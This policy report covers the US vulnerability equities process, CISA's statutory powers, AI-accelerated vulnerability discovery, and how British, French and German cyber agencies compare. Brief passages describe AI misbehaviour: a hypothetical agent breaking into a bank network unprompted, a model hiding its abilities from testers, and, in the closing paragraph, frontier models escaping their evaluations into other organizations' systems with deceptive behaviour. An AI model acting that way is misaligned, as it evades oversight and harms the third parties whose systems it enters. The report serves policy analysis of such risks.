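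The members may not always divide this way. In *After the Flood*, written with former CISA strategist Jason Healey, Daniel (2026) recalls that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some flaws because those flaws were so dangerous.

Homeland Security can recommend disclosure, vote for it and contest a decision to keep a flaw secret, but it has no veto. It also can't tell a software maker about a flaw the NSA discovered on its own authority. If it loses a vote, its best chance is to persuade the National Security Council, whose staff work for the president. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zetter that the public still doesn't know how many decisions are unanimous, how many involve offensive agencies outvoting defensive ones, or how many follow an appeal.

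Congress has written only the reporting requirements into law. A president can rewrite the rest of the process, including Homeland Security's seat in it, as long as the administration informs the congressional intelligence committees. Healey told Zetter that a new administration could easily reverse the presumption of disclosure and keep flaws secret unless there was a reason to disclose them.

### Thirty-nine disclosures

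For years, officials said the government disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviewed, without giving the number. The first official count came in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page that Wyden published in early 2025. In fiscal 2023, agencies disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to makers or the public. Of these, 29 were new submissions, and the other ten were flaws the board had decided in earlier years to keep secret. The law also calls for the number that makers later patched, but the office said the intelligence agencies do not collect it.

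The page does not include the number of flaws the board kept. If the 90 percent claim held for new submissions that year, 29 disclosures would mean the board kept about three. At that rate, it would have taken more than three years to accumulate the ten older flaws. That is possible, since the process was 13 years old, but the published figures can't confirm it.

Even an accurate figure of 90 percent would be a poor measure of how exposed the public is. A flaw in an obscure printer would count the same as one in every iPhone, and agencies have the most reason to withhold the flaws that affect the most people. The figure would also exclude flaws bought under nondisclosure agreements, which never come up for review.

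The ten reversals suggest that the annual review is more than a formality, but they also show that the board can leave the public exposed for at least a year before changing its mind. Zetter cites a 2017 study by RAND, a research organization, of zero-days that a seller had made available to the government. These flaws generally lasted seven years or more before someone reported them or the software's maker removed them by accident.

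### More flaws, and more people finding them

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing how quickly people find and exploit flaws. Its counts, reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), show new entries in the CVE catalog rising from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The August figure is more than a fifth of the 2025 total of 48,171 given in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

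Google's count of exploited vulnerabilities has grown more slowly than the number of disclosures. It rose from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, and Google found that attackers had exploited only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Attackers exploited an average of 11 zero-days a month, up from eight. Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerability work at CISA, said in October that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*.

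AI-found flaws look more serious than others. Half of the AI-found flaws that Google identified allow an attacker to run programs on someone else's machine, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. Google's researchers think this is largely because security teams tend to aim AI tools at sensitive code. The number of AI-found flaws is uncertain, because the catalog has no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix their own flaws without listing them.

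Some flaws come from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program that gives selected organizations early access to its Claude Mythos model. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* puts the program's total at more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. At Microsoft, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint in April alone, according to internal documents Dudley reported on in *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*.

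In the equities process, the chance that someone else will find the same flaw matters more than the number of flaws, because keeping a flaw secret is easiest to justify when nobody else is likely to discover it. RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders found a little under 6 percent of the flaws in its sample each year. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a very different case from April 2026. Security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let shoppers check out for free, and the store's software vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks.

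That flaw was probably easier to find than the ones the NSA most wants to keep. A harder case came in the autumn, when the developers of PHP, the programming language behind most websites, fixed flaws that would have let strangers run commands on a server. Researchers using AI had privately reported the flaws in August, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*. Amazon saw someone trying to exploit them four days before the developers announced them. The attackers may have found the flaws themselves or learned of the coming fix, but either way the flaws stayed secret for only about two months after the researchers reported them.

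Daniel and Healey argue that the United States must change how it keeps software flaws for offensive operations because AI is finding so many vulnerabilities. Their view carries some weight because Daniel publicly defended the process after Heartbleed. The yearly review of retained flaws looks especially out of date. It was frequent enough when a flaw could stay secret for seven years, but not if ten other people can find the same flaw in six weeks. A board that reviews flaws one at a time would also struggle if the NSA's own models began finding thousands of them.

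The board's judgments of severity may also be out of date within a year. Gazlay said his team had used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw, one that could only knock a system offline, into one that let an attacker run programs on it. The board might reasonably keep a flaw secret because it seems minor, and that judgment could be wrong within a few months.

If software flaws are abundant, the NSA could lose less by disclosing one, since it can look for another. It may also be able to keep using the disclosed flaw for a while. Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* cites figures showing that a week after the PHP announcement, the United States had patched more than a quarter of its exposed services and China about 4 percent. American spies could have kept using that flaw against many Chinese systems after it became public. But most exposed American services were also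 still open, so the case for disclosing early depends on helping people patch quickly, which is the kind of work CISA does.

### Flaws that companies report

When a company reports a flaw to get it fixed, the board usually does not have to decide whether to keep it secret. The charter exempts flaws that come from security researchers or from the response to an attack, if the government intends to disclose them quickly. A report to CISA through VINCE-NT, the platform it has used since September 2026, normally qualifies for this exemption. If the company reports the flaw to the software's maker, the charter treats the flaw as publicly known, and the board has nothing to decide. The PHP flaws, for example, went straight to the language's developers.

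However, the exemption does not define "quickly", and it does not forbid an offensive agency that sees the report from using the flaw until a patch arrives. In the PHP case, that would have given the agency two months. If the company had shared the flaw under the 2015 law, that law's limits on use would restrict the agency. The question has become more practical now that the Department of War helps run the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. A company that worries about this can tell the maker first and the government afterwards.

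How a flaw is handled depends on who finds it. If a bank's engineers use an AI model to find a flaw in the router, they can report it to the maker the same day. If an NSA analyst or contractor finds the same flaw with the same model, it goes to the secretariat under the charter. If a broker finds it and sells it to the NSA under a nondisclosure agreement, the board may never discuss it.

### A vote on flaws, but not on models

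The charter gives Homeland Security no say over which AI models the NSA and Cyber Command use to look for flaws. The board considers each flaw separately, and only after an agency has found it.

The process would be hard to extend to AI models themselves because no software maker can patch away a model's skill at hacking. Disclosing a flaw eventually ends its value to attackers, but a model given to defenders remains just as useful to the NSA, so a board would have to decide who may use it, how soon and under what limits. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes Project Glasswing as Anthropic's attempt at a private-sector equities process, in which software makers get time to fix their flaws before others can use similar models. One of the discussion's two guests advises Anthropic, so its praise for the idea should be discounted somewhat. Anthropic chose who got in, and no civilian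 agency had a right to vote on the list.

An AI safety advocate might still want an equities board for powerful models. A seat on it would let CISA learn what the offensive agencies wanted and object before they got it. The experience since 2010 suggests also asking for a board established by statute, a secretariat outside the NSA, and a published count of the cases in which the offensive side prevailed. Without these, the offensive agencies could ignore the board for three years, as they did after 2010, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

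CISA has more influence over flaws that never reach the board. It is the sole sponsor of the CVE program, and it handles reports from researchers who want a software maker to act on a flaw. A growing number of those reports come from private researchers using AI models, and the NSA has no vote on them. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who runs CISA's vulnerability coordination, said in April 2026 that AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should have a larger part in the CVE program, Infosecurity Magazine reported. They could become numbering authorities, which assign CVE identifiers and publish flaws themselves, as about 500 organizations already do.

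## CISA's founding law of 2018: its duties and its limits

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018 created CISA from the National Protection and Programs Directorate, an office in the headquarters of the Department of Homeland Security that was already doing most of the same work. The Act supports the usual claims of people who recommend CISA as a partner, that it only defends and does not regulate, but less firmly than they tend to assume.

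### From directorate to agency

By 2017 the directorate was doing more than its formal status in the department reflected. In *Supporting Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security* (2017), a short House speech, the Rhode Island Democrat James Langevin pointed out that it was only "notionally a headquarters component". It ran the government's leading incident response teams, a 24-hour watch floor, and a division that helped other agencies defend their networks. The bill would give it the same standing as Customs and Border Protection. Langevin also hoped the bill would make clear that Homeland Security was the main agency for domestic cybersecurity in peacetime.

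Few members of Congress opposed the bill. Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the House committee on homeland security, introduced it in July 2017, and his committee approved it by voice vote without amendments, according to FCW's *NPPD reorg bill moves on to full House* (2017). Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, said Congress should have acted sooner. The House passed the bill that December, the Senate passed an amended version in October 2018, and President Trump signed it on November 16.

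The sponsors talked mostly about organization. Rep. McCaul wanted a stand-alone body that would strengthen "our civilian cyber-defenses", according to his office's *McCaul CISA to enhance resilience of critical infrastructure*. Congress had already chosen a civilian department for this work, most clearly when it kept the military from running the entry point for reports under the 2015 sharing law. A congressional report quoted in FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* adds a practical reason for the new agency, to "share information and build greater trust" with companies and other partners.

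The change was modest. The committee report from the U.S. House of Representatives (2017) describes the bill as writing existing activities into law, and the Congressional Budget Office expected it to have a negligible effect on the budget. The Act authorizes no additional money and may not be read as giving the secretary of homeland security new "programmatic, regulatory, or enforcement authorities". CISA therefore began with a clearer name, a director, a list of duties and the powers the old office already had.

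### Protective duties, and no ban on offense

The *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018* gives CISA's director eleven responsibilities. The first is to "lead cybersecurity and critical infrastructure security programs, operations, and associated policy". Others are to secure federal information systems, coordinate a national effort against risks to critical infrastructure, and provide "technical assistance" to the owners of that infrastructure "upon request". The rest cover planning, emergency communications and working with other bodies.

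The Act also defines "asset response", which separates CISA's job from police work. If intruders lock a hospital's files, asset response means helping the hospital contain the damage and recover, and finding other hospitals with the same weakness. Going after the intruders is "threat response", which the government assigns mainly to the FBI. The Act requires CISA to coordinate with threat response but not to carry it out.

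CISA is described as purely defensive because none of the eleven duties involves breaking into anyone's computer. But the Act does not explicitly forbid offensive operations, and the last item on the list lets the director carry out other duties "prescribed by law or delegated by the Secretary".

The absence of a grant of authority still matters, because a federal agency can act only on authority that the Constitution or a statute provides. Breaking into computers is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which exempts the authorized work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but CISA is neither. The secretary of homeland security also cannot delegate a power that the department does not have. This last argument is weaker because the department includes the Secret Service, which investigates computer crime, and a determined lawyer might try to pass some of its authority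 to CISA. It would be hard to stretch that authority into a power to attack a foreign government's networks.

The Act does not prohibit CISA from taking an offensive role, so Congress could give it one just by adding a paragraph to a long defense bill. An explicit ban would be a stronger safeguard, because sponsors would have to repeal it and opponents would probably notice.

The Act also does little to separate CISA's staff from the agencies that conduct offensive operations. The secretary of homeland security can arrange for the NSA, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency to lend staff to CISA for "analytic functions and related duties". The department may receive intelligence from other agencies and share its own analysis with those that have related responsibilities. A developer who talks to CISA can be fairly sure that CISA will not use the information to break into systems, but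 an analyst on loan from the NSA may be in the meeting.

### CISA's powers over agencies and companies

CISA's strongest power comes from a 2014 law on federal information security, which lets the secretary of homeland security issue binding operational directives. These are compulsory orders to protect federal systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. The 2018 Act made CISA's director responsible for carrying out that law. Directives cover civilian agencies but not Defense Department or intelligence agency systems. A February 2026 directive requires agencies to find and remove internet-facing devices that their makers no longer support, and Directive 26-04, from June, sets deadlines for fixing flaws based on their risk.

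CISA can order a federal agency to act but cannot punish it for refusing. FCW's *DHS grapples with cyber enforcement* (2019) quotes a 2018 remark by Jeanette Manfra, then a senior cybersecurity official at the Department of Homeland Security: "We're not going to kick some federal agency off the Internet." She added that the department had no authority to impose fines.

The directives have had mixed results. GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined the five directives in force in December 2018 and a random sample of 12 agencies, and found that directives had often strengthened federal security. A December 2024 directive required agencies to adopt a set of secure settings for cloud services such as email, including a second proof of identity at login. Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reported that 88 of 102 agencies missed the June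 2025 deadline, and 78 still fell short the following February. The department's inspector general concluded that CISA "lacks the authority necessary" to require full and timely compliance.

The count is harsh, because an agency that adopted every setting but one still failed. But agencies also missed simpler deadlines. Forty did not submit a complete inventory of their cloud accounts on time, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements* (2026). CISA had held more than 80 outreach sessions, helped 17 organizations with the setup, sent alerts to late agencies, and reported them to the Office of Management and Budget. That office helps shape every agency's budget, so it can apply pressure that CISA cannot.

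A directive can also hurt a private company indirectly. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus firm, because it feared that the Russian government could exploit the software's access to agency computers. Kaspersky, which sued unsuccessfully, lost federal customers and much of its reputation, even though the order did not fine it or forbid it to sell to anyone else.

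Threat hunting means searching a network for intruders whom the alarms have missed, by looking through records of logins, connections and running programs. In December 2020, officials learned that Russian spies had spent months inside several federal departments after hiding malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds. The annual defense law enacted on January 1, 2021, lets CISA hunt on federal civilian networks without needing permission from the agencies that run them. CISA may hunt on a private network only if the owner invites it.

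The same defense law gave CISA a limited power to issue administrative subpoenas, which are legal demands for information that need no judge's approval in advance. CISA scans the internet for vulnerable equipment but often cannot tell who owns a machine it finds. The machine's address may lead only to an internet provider, which knows the customer but cannot freely disclose the name. If the machine appears to belong to critical infrastructure, CISA can require the provider to identify the customer so that CISA can warn them. Home computers and household routers are exempt. If the provider refuses, the Justice Department can ask a court to enforce the demand. The subpoena does not require the machine's owner to do anything.

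Everything else CISA does for companies is voluntary. Under the U.S. Code, it helps private operators of critical systems "upon request". CISA offers them free scans of their internet-facing systems, security assessments and emergency help after an attack, and it plans defenses with some of them through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. It has had fewer people to do this work since it lost staff in 2025.

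### Two exceptions to "non-regulatory"

For its first five years, CISA regulated one group of private companies, those that held dangerous chemicals. Congress created the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2006 because it feared that terrorists would steal such chemicals or blow them up on site. Plants that held more than a set amount of certain substances had to report it, and the Department of Homeland Security ranked the plants by risk. The riskiest, more than 3,000 of them, had to write security plans that met federal standards and admit inspectors. The department could fine a plant or order it to stop operating. One of the standards covered computer security, so CISA could require these companies to protect their networks.

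The 2018 Act moved the chemical plant security program into CISA and listed it among the new agency's functions. CISA thereby took over the program's regulatory powers, though the Act granted no new ones. The program still needed periodic renewal from Congress. In July 2023 the House voted almost unanimously to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul, who later held up the renewal of the 2015 sharing law, objected to passing the extension by unanimous consent, and the program expired. Bills to revive it stalled over the next two years. CISA still offers chemical plants advice, which they can decline.

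The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is the other exception, though CISA has yet to use the main power it provides. The rule CISA proposed in April 2024 would require covered organizations to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

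CISA has repeatedly missed its target dates for the final CIRCIA rule, including October 2025 and May 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *US*), and September 2026. The rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Companies have no duty to report under CIRCIA until CISA publishes the rule and it takes effect, which is expected in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

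Congress encouraged companies to comply by generally barring regulators from bringing cases based on what companies report under the law. If CISA suspects that a company has hidden an incident, it can ask for information, then issue a subpoena, and then refer the matter to the Justice Department, which can go to court. Information obtained by subpoena lacks this protection, and CISA may pass it to a regulator or prosecutor, so a company that hides an incident risks the legal action it hoped to avoid.

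The rule would cover some AI incidents. The National Law Review's summary defines an incident as an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority" an information system or the information on it. A large AI developer would probably belong to the information technology sector and have to report the theft of a model's weights. The definition does not require a human attacker, so if a developer's AI agent broke into a bank's network on its own, the bank would apparently have to report it. Like the 2015 sharing law, the rule would not cover a case in which a model hid its abilities from testers.

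CIRCIA requires companies to report cyber incidents, but it does not allow CISA to order them to fix the problems involved. Now that the chemical program has ended, CISA cannot compel any private organization to improve its security, though it can compel some to provide information.

### Trust and leverage

Defenders of this arrangement argue that companies are candid with CISA because it can't punish them. A hospital's lawyers will worry less about calling CISA on the first night of an attack if it can't fine the hospital. CISA then learns about the attack sooner and can warn others. Regulators elsewhere in government can impose requirements, and CISA can advise them.

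The United States already divides responsibility for air safety this way. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules. Airlines and manufacturers carry out most of the board's recommendations. But the board can subpoena evidence, so its influence does not depend on airlines volunteering information.

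The usual objection to relying on voluntary cooperation is that well-run companies ask for assessments, while badly run ones do not return calls. A company also pays the full cost of a repair, while much of the harm from an attack falls on its customers and neighbors, so even an honest manager may reasonably put off the repair.

The Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021 supports this reply. After criminals locked its office computers, Colonial shut down a pipeline that carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. The company contacted the FBI, which brought in CISA. Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told senators that he did not think Colonial would have called his agency on its own. Later that month the Transportation Security Administration, which is also part of Homeland Security and does regulate pipelines, ordered operators to report incidents to CISA. Congress passed CIRCIA in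 March 2022.

CISA's free threat feed also suggests that trust is not enough. The feed lost most of its participants after 2020, even though CISA had no power to use anything they sent against them. Some may have left because the feed wasn't useful, which would mean that trust matters less than whether the agency offers something useful.

Regulation does not always destroy trust. The chemical industry's main trade association supported the federal anti-terrorism standards for chemical plants and lobbied to restore them after they lapsed. Owners of large plants had already paid for fences and guards, and they preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state rules. They may also have liked that cheaper competitors had to meet it.

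The evidence supports the argument that trust gets companies to share information, but it also supports critics who doubt that trust gets them to make repairs. Companies withhold information when they fear lawsuits or penalties, which is why both the 2015 and 2022 laws protect what they report. Few managers, however, will shut down a profitable system because an agency they trust asked them to. An AI developer might tell CISA about a flaw in its model sooner than it would tell a regulator, but if it wanted to release the model anyway, CISA could only try to persuade it not to.

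### A water company ignores a warning

In July 2026 attackers changed the passwords on water-sector controllers exposed to the internet. Some utilities had to run equipment by hand and tell customers to boil their water, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges OMB to Update IoT, OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026). Suppose CISA later finds another exposed controller, which sets the chlorine level for a town and still has the password printed in its manual. Its IP address belongs to an internet provider.

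CISA can subpoena the provider, which identifies the customer as a private water company. CISA then has to notify the company, normally within a week. It explains the danger and offers a free assessment. The manager doesn't reply, because he thinks that the controller is too obscure to attract anyone and that taking it offline would mean paying someone to drive out to the plant at night.

CISA can call again, send a regional adviser to visit, or publish a general warning about that make of controller without naming the company. It cannot order the company to disconnect the controller, fine it, or log in and change the password. Until an attack happens, the subpoena law also generally bars CISA from passing the name it obtained to another federal agency. CISA could share the name if it identified the company some other way, perhaps because a state official recognized the equipment.

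Others could then do more than CISA.

| Who | What they could do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Order the company to act if a threatened attack endangers public health | It must show that the danger is imminent and substantial |
| State water or utility regulators | Inspect the plant, fine the company or attach conditions to its rates | Many lack cybersecurity rules or staff |
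| FBI | Search the controller with a warrant and remove an intruder's software | It needs evidence of a crime |
| Federal Trade Commission | Sue if the company misled customers about its security | A controller that holds no customer data makes a weak case |
| The internet provider | Disconnect the controller, if its contract allows | It could interrupt the water supply and lose a customer |

In March 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states sued with the support of water industry associations, an appeals court suspended the policy, and the EPA withdrew it that October. So even an agency with legal power over an industry may not clearly have power over that industry's cybersecurity.

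The FBI has gone further, though only after a crime. In April 2021 a court let it delete software that intruders had planted on hundreds of privately owned email servers in the United States, without asking the owners first. The FBI did not repair the flaw that had let the intruders in. In the water company's case, the FBI would have to wait until someone had broken in, and by then the chlorine level might be wrong.

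If attackers reach the controller after the CIRCIA rule takes effect, the company may have to report the incident to CISA within 72 hours, provided it is large enough for the rule to cover. If the company stayed silent, CISA could compel an answer, but it still couldn't order the company to change the password.

If the exposed system belonged to an AI developer, CISA could identify and warn the owner in the same way, as long as the system appeared to be part of critical infrastructure. But no federal regulator has the kind of power over AI developers that the EPA has over water companies, so the table would be shorter. CISA's best chance of forcing a change would be a directive like the one against Kaspersky, telling civilian agencies to stop using the developer's products until it fixed the problem. The directive would not cover the Pentagon, which could keep buying the products.

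## Cyber defense agencies in Britain, France and Germany

CISA belongs to a domestic security department and has no authority to break into foreign systems. Britain does the same defensive work inside GCHQ, the agency that intercepts foreign communications, while France and Germany keep it outside their intelligence services. Comparing the three countries' agencies can show how much this difference matters to a company with something to report, or to an AI safety advocate looking for a partner.

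### The NCSC, a branch of GCHQ

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) opened in October 2016. It combined GCHQ's information security arm with several smaller bodies, including the national computer emergency response team. GCHQ shares responsibility for offensive cyber operations with the Ministry of Defence. David Lidington, then the minister in charge of cyber strategy, told a parliamentary committee in June 2018 that the NCSC had "one foot in intelligence but the other in the public-facing arena".

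Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, said in the transcript of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Cyber Security* (2018) that about a third of his 740 or so staff did core GCHQ operational work, often with experience in signals intelligence. GCHQ's budget paid for much of the staffing, and the Ministry of Defence also contributed.

### A defender in the chair

GCHQ published its procedure for handling software flaws in November 2018, a year after the White House published its new charter. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, from the judge-led watchdog that oversees British surveillance powers (IPCO), describes three bodies that take part. When a GCHQ analyst finds a flaw, a technical panel from across the intelligence agencies examines it. An Equity Board, which brings in other departments as required, then considers whether to disclose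 it. A senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, chairs the board and answers to the NCSC's chief executive. The chief executive chairs the third body, which oversees the process and can take disputed cases.

GCHQ is expected to disclose flaws by default and should keep one secret only if there is a "clear and overriding national security benefit", according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. GCHQ reviews each decision within twelve months. In exceptional cases, the NCSC's chief executive can refer a decision to GCHQ's director and then to the foreign secretary.

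Homeland Security has only one of ten seats on the American board that decides whether to disclose software vulnerabilities, but in Britain the head of the defensive agency normally makes the final decision. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* (2018) suggested that this might reflect a greater concern with harm at home, but also noted that the agency's head, Ciaran Martin, was a director of GCHQ and so worked for one of the parties. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, objected in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that the people deciding came almost entirely from the intelligence community.

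The British process also exempts flaws that a partner such as the NSA has shared with GCHQ. If the American board votes to keep a router flaw secret and the NSA shares it with GCHQ, the NCSC does not have to consider whether to tell the manufacturer.

Some evidence suggests that the defenders do win arguments over disclosure. In 2019 the NCSC told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a major vulnerability that could have let a malicious program spread between Windows computers without any action by their users, much as WannaCry had. The flaw would have been valuable to spies. Tech Monitor had already reported that the NCSC was among the top five contributors to a Microsoft scheme that rewards people who find flaws. Lawfare contrasted the BlueKeep disclosure with the lack of data on American decisions.

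Outsiders can't tell how typical these cases are, because the process published in 2018 did not require GCHQ to release counts, even incomplete ones like the American figure of 39. IPCO, which can inspect GCHQ's decisions, reported after its 2019 visits that GCHQ was making careful, evidence-based decisions about individual flaws, but questioned how far it assessed their combined risk over time. This is a serious gap, because there may be a good reason to keep each of fifty flaws secret, yet keeping them all secret may leave the country's hospitals and banks badly exposed.

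Regulations gave IPCO's oversight of the process a legal basis in December 2022. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists this oversight among the duties that the commissioner had taken on without extra funding, and reports a budget cut of about 4 percent for 2025–26.

### ANSSI, under the prime minister

France created the Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information (ANSSI) by decree in July 2009. ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) describes it as the national authority for both cybersecurity and cyber defense. It belongs to the prime minister's services and answers to the secretary-general for defense and national security, who coordinates security policy between ministries. The foreign intelligence service and the military cyber command belong to the defense ministry, so no minister below the prime minister is responsible for both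 ANSSI and the state's hackers. A presentation from the Ministère de la Défense's *Cyberdefense* (2011) described ANSSI's legal status as the most autonomous one available to an office that carries out a core state function.

A 2018 French government review of cyber defense defended this separation, partly because companies accept help more readily from an agency that does not spy. Since 2016, French law has also let researchers acting in good faith report security flaws to ANSSI, which keeps their identity confidential and need not tell prosecutors.

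The separation has limits. ANSSI meets the intelligence services and the cyber command in a coordination center that deals with major attacks. A 2013 law also lets state services enter the computers behind a serious attack to study it and stop its effects, under conditions that the prime minister sets. The law does not exclude ANSSI from doing this. France does not appear to have published an equities process, so it is unclear whether ANSSI has any say when the intelligence services want to keep a software flaw secret.

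### BSI and the Interior Ministry

Germany's Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik (BSI) dates from 1991 and grew out of the cipher office of the BND, the foreign intelligence service. It now belongs to the Interior Ministry, which also runs the federal police and the domestic intelligence service. Both have reasons to want access to suspects' phones and computers.

*Die „Unabhängigkeit“ des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik* (Herpig 2020) puts the independence of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, BSI, in quotation marks, and discusses its part in developing malware and its origins in the BND, the foreign intelligence service. In 2015 the German news site netzpolitik.org published documents showing that BSI staff had helped the federal criminal police with software for secretly monitoring suspects' computers, although BSI had publicly denied working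 on it. Companies that reported flaws to BSI in those years had reason to worry that it might pass the information on.

Herpig sets out several possible reforms. BSI's president could become the federal government's information security officer. The ministry could keep the power to check that BSI obeys the law but no longer direct BSI's technical work. BSI could also move to another ministry, or become a supreme federal authority that belongs to none.

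The German coalition that took office in December 2021 promised to make BSI more independent. It also promised that the state would stop buying software flaws or keeping them open, and that BSI would lead a process for getting them fixed. The Interior Ministry made greater independence for BSI a goal in its *Cybersicherheitsagenda*.

In October 2022, however, the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, removed BSI's president, Arne Schönbohm, after a satirical television show accused him of ties to an association with Russian connections. The ministry's preliminary inquiry found no grounds for disciplinary action. The government later proposed making it easier to dismiss the head of BSI. *Unabhängigkeit des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik (BSI)* (2024), by the digital policy campaign group D64, objected that this contradicted the coalition agreement. The coalition collapsed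 in November 2024 without carrying out either promise.

BSI's current law (lexmea, *BSI-Gesetz*, 2025) leaves the agency under the Interior Ministry but requires it to base its work on scientific and technical findings. The government has partly adopted one of Herpig's reforms. An organization chart from BMDS (2026), the digital ministry founded in 2025, lists BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, as the federal government's chief information security officer. In September 2026 the government dropped plans for a constitutional amendment that would have strengthened BSI, according to Fame Systems' *German Government Drops Constitutional Change for Cybersecurity Agency BSI* (2026). The Interior Ministry now intends to work more closely with the German states within the existing rules.

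### Powers over companies

All three countries now impose some cybersecurity duties on private companies, but their agencies play very different parts in enforcing them.

| Agency | What companies must do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC | Operators of essential services must manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Sector regulators, with fines of up to £17 million; the NCSC only advises |
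| ANSSI | Operators of vital services must follow security rules and report incidents; software makers must report significant flaws to ANSSI and to users | ANSSI and approved auditors inspect operators; courts can fine them |
| BSI | About 30,000 organizations must register, manage their risks and report incidents | BSI, with fines of up to €10 million, or 2 percent of worldwide turnover for the largest companies |

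The NCSC therefore has the closest ties to secret intelligence and the least power over companies. Martin told the committee that he had never met a systemic refusal to cooperate among critical companies. He said that one company, which he would not name, had spent more than £300 million on its security after an incident in 2014, on his organization's advice. He had an obvious interest in giving a favorable account, but at the same hearing he called information sharing outside the financial sector the "great disappointment" of western cybersecurity over the previous decade.

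Germany's BSI is a regulator but is not independent. It can fine a hospital group or a software company, and the ministry that supervises it also supervises the police. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October 2026, would extend cyber regulation to new sectors.

### Access to secrets, or a clean mandate

Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director when GCHQ published its equities process, argued that an NCSC outside GCHQ would see fewer of the flaws and have less say over them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*. The NSA's years of bypassing the American equities process support his argument.

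Integration should also help defenders learn about attacks, because GCHQ can read some of the attackers' communications. The evidence for this benefit is weaker, because it did not always reach companies and regulators. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Cyber Security of the UK's Critical National Infrastructure* (2018) collected their complaints. The financial regulator thought that the government classified too much information and released it too slowly. A water industry representative said his sector did not have enough information to understand why the government rated the threat to it as low. One academic witness said information flowed only from industry to the NCSC.

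Emily Taylor of Chatham House, a London research institute, traced such problems to the NCSC's position within GCHQ. GCHQ gathers intelligence and keeps it private, while the NCSC has to give away a usable version of it. She recommended formally separating the two. Rob Shaw of NHS Digital, which ran much of the health service's technology, said that after WannaCry the NCSC sometimes had to take a "security view", but that he would always put patient safety before intelligence. He gave no example of the NCSC's priorities endangering a patient, so his evidence shows a tension but not that it caused harm.

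Being part of GCHQ has not driven British organizations away from the NCSC. Enrollment in its Early Warning service, which tells organizations about signs of attack on their networks, rose by 52 percent in a year, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. As with CISA's threat feed, organizations may care more about whether the warnings are useful than about who runs the service. But receiving warnings carries little risk. A company that reports an unpatched flaw, or shares evidence of what its AI model can do, has more reason to mind that the NCSC is part of GCHQ.

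An AI developer with such a flaw would probably be safest reporting it to ANSSI. It would have to rely on French practice, though, because no public rule prevents ANSSI from passing the flaw on. An advocate who wants governments to stop keeping flaws secret has more reason to prefer the British arrangement, in which cyber defenders have real influence over which flaws the intelligence agencies keep.

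### AI guidance and the AI institutes

In Britain, the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models, while the NCSC tells organizations how to protect themselves. In April 2026, after the institute found that Claude Mythos was substantially better at cyberattacks than any other model it had tested, ministers wrote to business leaders and directed them to the NCSC's advice, as techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* describes. The NCSC also uses frontier AI to search government code for flaws.

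In August 2026 the NCSC commented on a problem closer to misalignment, after frontier models had broken out of their evaluations and into other organizations' systems. According to the NCSC, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, referred to "unsanctioned actions" and "human-like deceptive behaviour". He called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight, and warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. He otherwise advised following established cybersecurity practice.

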